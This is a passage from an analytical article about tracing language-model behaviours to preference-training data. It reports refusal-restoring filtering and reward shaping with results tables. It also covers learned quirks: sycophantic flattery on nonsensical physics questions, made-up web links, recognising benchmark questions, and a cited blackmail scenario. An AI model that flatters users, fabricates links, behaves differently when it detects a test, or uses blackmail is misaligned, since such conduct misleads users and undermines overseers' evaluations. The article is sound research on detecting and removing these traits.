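This is a fairly easy test, because the team measured the predictions and the outcomes with the same kind of features and took the test prompts from Dolci itself. The result shows that the model moved towards the preferred responses on familiar prompts, but predicting behaviour on new prompts or a score on a safety benchmark would be harder. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the method, which it is building into Silico, a platform for designing models. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, invites readers to sign up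 for Silico and quotes only the higher figure, although it acknowledges that some corrections were only partly successful.

### Repairing refusals in Dolci and Tulu 3

The analysis found that Dolci contains preference pairs that teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Many present the request as fiction, with a preferred response that complies and a rejected one that refuses. In an example from Goodfire, the model refused to describe an illegally modified handgun for a thriller before preference training, but tried to help afterwards.

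To fix this, the team gave every response a refusal score, using the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response's refusal score exceeded the preferred response's by the most. DataRx ranks fine-tuning examples with a similar score.

The second method, reward shaping, keeps every pair but adds an offset to the training loss:

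loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)).

Here σ is the logistic function, Δ measures how far the model has already shifted towards the preferred response, and β is a constant. The refusal scores of the preferred and rejected responses, in standard deviations, are s⁺ and s⁻. Suppose λ = −2. If the preferred response complies and scores 1.5 below the rejected refusal, the offset is +3, so at the start of training the pair has only about a tenth of its normal influence. If the preferred response is a refusal that scores 1.5 above the rejected response, the offset is −3 and the influence nearly doubles. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals more than training on the unmodified data would, which removing pairs can't do directly.

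The table gives percentages for three models trained on Dolci and for Tulu 3 70B, which was trained on a separate preference dataset, also called Tulu 3. The general score averages 17 tests, mostly of reasoning and mathematics.

| Model and measure | Before preference training | Standard training | 5% of pairs removed | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful responses | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
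| Harmless requests answered | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
| General score | 40.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, harmful responses | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Harmless requests answered | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
| General score | 54.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, harmful responses | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Harmless requests answered | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| General score | 58.8 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
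| Tulu 3 70B, harmful responses | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 |
| General score | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

Standard preference training raised every model's general score but also made every model more likely to give harmful responses. The share of harmless requests answered rose by 8 to 10 percentage points, so the models became more compliant overall. Removing 5% of the pairs kept more than 80% of the gain in general score and most of the protection against harmful responses. After training without those pairs, all four models gave harmful responses no more often than before preference training and answered more harmless requests, so greater caution alone can't explain the improvement.

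Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which reduced harmful responses the most. But at these settings, every model answered fewer harmless requests after reward shaping than after filtering, and three of the four answered fewer than before preference training. For a developer who cares about over-refusal, filtering looks like the better compromise. The team tried several settings on the two smaller models and reported the best, which probably inflates those results a little. On the larger models, they tried only one setting for each of these two methods.

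### Narrow behaviours that filtering didn't fix

The second analysis found stranger problems. One group of pairs rewards fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and their flatulence kills the fish. Others reward web links on sensitive subjects, flattery in reply to nonsensical physics questions, and knowing which benchmark a question comes from. The team tried to stop a Llama model from learning each behaviour, and tested it on 100 prompts for each. Lower numbers are better, and the reward-shaping column gives results for the strongest setting.

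| Behaviour | Before preference training | Standard training | Examples removed | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identified | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 | Not tried |
| Made-up links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Physics flattery | 1.32 | 2.18 | Not tried | 1.80 |

Removing examples barely helped. The team deleted all 9,732 pairs whose preferred response contained a link, 3.75% of the data, but this removed only about 15% of the increase. For the fan fiction, the team later found a much larger group of similar stories in Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data. The model may have learned the genre there, so that other, loosely related preference pairs were enough to make it write fan fiction.

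### Why removal worked for refusals

The amount of data removed doesn't explain the difference, since the refusal filter removed 5% of the pairs, while Google DeepMind dropped 7% of its prompts for date confusion and 5% for blackmail.

How well tracing works probably depends most on the type of behaviour. Refusals are easy to recognise, and a single direction in the model's activations captures them fairly well, so one score can find many of the training pairs that weaken them. Role-play, flattery and made-up links overlap with other things the model learns from the data, so it can still pick them up after a developer removes the obvious examples.

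The training stage may also matter. All four models already refused most harmful requests before preference training, so the filter only had to keep them from losing that behaviour. In the Gemini experiments, the student was a pretrained model that had not yet learned to be an assistant, so it had to fill any gap left by filtering using Gemini's remaining responses. Preference training also learns from the difference between two responses, so a quirk that both share should largely cancel out, whereas supervised fine-tuning copies every quirk. But the stage can't explain everything, since the links and fan fiction survived filtering in preference training too.

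Reward shaping and replacing responses have an advantage over deletion because they can push the model in the opposite direction. This may be why reward shaping undid 44% of the increase in physics flattery, though it hardly affected the links. Bhalla and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement only for the links.

The tests also differed. The harmful-request benchmarks closely match the score the team used to choose which pairs to remove, which makes an improvement easier to detect, but they don't measure whether an agent would behave better in something like the blackmail scenario. However, a poor match between the test and the filtered data can't explain why filtering failed for date confusion, because the date test closely resembled the prompts the team dropped.

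No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Applying the refusal filter to supervised fine-tuning data would help, as would replacing the preferred responses that contain made-up links instead of deleting them.

### What tracing can show about cause

Finding examples that resemble a behaviour doesn't show that they caused it. If the behaviour weakens after removing them and retraining, that is much better evidence. Removing a random 5% of pairs would be a useful control, but it seems very unlikely to cut harmful responses in Tulu 3 70B from 19.7% to 5.0%. The removed pairs therefore probably caused much of the loss of refusals in these runs.

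A developer learns less when removing a group of examples doesn't remove the trait. If either of two groups is enough to teach the trait, removing one at a time changes nothing, so both look harmless. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about training data attribution, which usually estimates the effect of removing a few examples. Such methods suit a trait that depends on those few examples, but not one that any large sample of the data would teach.

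Replacing responses can reveal this kind of cause, but it changes their wording, length, reasoning and tendency to refuse all at once. The team knows that Gemini's responses matter, but not which examples or features of them transmit the traits despite the filter.

This kind of tracing also requires access to the training data. In a September 2026 account of Goodfire's work, Ai2 credits the result to its release of the individual preference pairs, intermediate models and training recipes. Ai2 has an interest in promoting its open models, but the claim is plausible because outsiders can't retrain a model on data they don't have. The same account says Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to particular examples, which is more cautious than Goodfire's own statement that removing the faulty data removes the fault in the model.

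A developer who finds suspicious examples should therefore test both deleting them and replacing them with good responses. In the medical study, too, rewriting the doctors' answers probably improved safety more than selecting among them did. Goodfire plans to add targeted rewriting to its method, and to check in advance what a model would learn from the rewritten data.
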